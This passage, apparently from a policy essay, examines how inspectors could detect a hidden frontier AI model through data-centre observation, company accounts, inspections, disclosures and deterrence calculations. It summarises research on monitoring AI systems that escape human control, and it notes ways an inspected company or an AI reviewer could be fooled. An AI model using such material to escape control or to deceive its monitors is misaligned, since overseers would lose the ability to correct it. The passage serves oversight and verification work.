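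The earliest evidence is the least specific. Epoch AI can watch a data centre being built, but at that stage the developer may not know which models it will run there. Company accounts come next, and they show only how much money the developer takes in and spends. Evidence of what the models can do comes last, from a leak or an accident.

In normal times, this hardly matters for a three-month lead, because a gap of that size is unremarkable. A twelve-month lead leaves some time to act on a leak, if enough people know the secret. If AI were driving very fast progress, nearly all of this evidence would come too late. By the time a slow set of accounts came out, a three-month lead could have grown to a year and a half without showing up in them.

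Parshall uses a different calculation to set a deadline for inspectors. A very long training run is a waste, because a run that starts later, with better chips and methods and more money, will overtake it. The longest run worth starting depends on how quickly all three are improving. At today's rates, the price-performance of hardware improves 1.37 times a year, algorithmic efficiency 3 times and spending 3.5 times:

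longest useful run = 1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

Under a treaty that slowed all three, inspectors would have about two years before their results were out of date, which is how long Parshall gives them to find a secret run. Without a treaty, they would have four and a half months, or just over three if AI made methods improve ninefold a year instead of threefold.

Faster analysis would help only a little, because most of the delay in the table comes before there is anything to analyse. Investigators have to wait for a company to publish its accounts, for example, however quickly an AI could read them. Bollinger and colleagues say that investigations using public sources take hours, days or weeks, and want AI to do the first sorting so that people can concentrate on the cases it flags.

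### Putting the sources together

Two papers from June 2026 suggest how to organise the work. Bollinger and colleagues studied AI systems that escape human control, not secretive developers. They interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 kinds of trace, from users' records of AI misbehaving to company purchases and filings. They thought the purchases and filings were easy to obtain but only moderately useful. Because no single technique covered everything, they proposed an international monitoring network in which governments, universities, charities and individual investigators would pool their findings in a common format and give more weight to evidence that is hard to manipulate.

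The network would have no power to demand anything, so it would rely on government AI safety institutes for private data. Some of these institutes already test models before release by agreement with the developers. Bollinger and colleagues think the most revealing records, such as cloud companies' logs and bills, will stay out of reach until laws require companies to share them. They would rather have philanthropists than the AI industry pay for the network, but they admit that donors can lose interest and that spies would want to break into it.

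Bollinger and colleagues' plan would need changing to find a hidden model, because one of its most promising sources is conversations that users post online, and a hidden model has no public users. The safety institutes also depend on the goodwill of the companies that would be under suspicion. The advice on company statements applies better to hidden models. Specialists told Bollinger and colleagues to treat AI companies as interested parties, because a dramatic story about a system "going rogue" may be meant for investors.

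The other paper, by Scher, lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is breaking a ban on certain AI research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for secret projects. For known companies, Scher favors automated methods, such as having an AI review the company's code and monitor what its models are working on. A hidden model at a leading developer is a secret project inside a known company. Automated review would cover only the computers the company had declared, so inspectors would still need an informant to find the rest.

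Some writers are confident about combined methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. MIRI, the research institute where Scher works, concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that its methods together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. That paper assumes an international agreement has already restricted AI development. No such agreement exists today, and nobody is required to look for secret training operations.

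### What kind of access would reveal ability?

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors who have found a data centre are still a long way from knowing what its owner does with it. Finding out how good the model is takes another step. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci expects that checks on overall figures, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the split between training and inference, won't be enough by themselves.

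Inspectors would do better to use each kind of access to get the next. A meter on the chips might show work that the company hadn't declared. Interviews could then reveal the project's name and who uses it, and the company's records could show where the model is stored. Finally, the inspectors could ask to test the model, which is the only step that measures its ability directly. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often replace monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. According to Scher, full-time inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

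Even with that much access, the company could hand over the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a protected part of the chip, which would confirm that the model being tested was the one the company used for its daily work. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a well-equipped state from cheating. Inspectors would also need more time than outside evaluators usually get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators have days rather than weeks, and often can't verify what the developer tells them about the model. It recommends the deepest access, which can include the model's internal workings, for models that may be a sudden step up in ability.

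An easier approach is to ask developers directly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes questions about how a company's internal models differ from its public ones, who can use the internal models and for what. It argues that reporting benchmark scores for internal models would take little effort, since developers already do this for the models they release. The questions wouldn't stop a developer determined to lie, but it would have to make specific false statements, which an employee could contradict, instead of staying silent.

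Developers will probably object mainly that inspections would expose their secrets. An inspector with access to code and models would see far more than the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could read everything and report only possible violations, though inspectors would have to make sure that it ran every time and that nobody had fooled it. The researchers who propose these measures also raise objections. Baker and colleagues worry that inspections could hinder innovation and concentrate power, and Scher worries that governments could use them for political repression. Stix and colleagues suggest that the government help companies with energy and security in return for openness about their internal models. A company that valued its secret lead more than cheap power would refuse.

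A refusal to be inspected is strong evidence of a hidden model only if companies without one rarely refuse. Suppose that inspections are voluntary, and that 90% of companies with a hidden model would refuse, along with 30% of companies without one. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and a refusal raises the probability that a company has a hidden model from 5% to 14%. If a law penalized refusal so heavily that only 3% of companies without a hidden model refused, while 90% of those with one still did, the ratio would be 30 and the probability would rise from 5% to 61%. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume that a country that won't cooperate has something to hide.

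The law also affects whether a company hides a model in the first place. Parshall uses a rule from the theory of inspections, by which a rational company will cheat only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Suppose a year of secrecy is worth $20 billion to a developer. If the largest penalty it faces is a European fine of about $1 billion, inspectors would need a 95% chance of catching the developer to deter it. If shareholders could recover $75 billion, a 21% chance would be enough.
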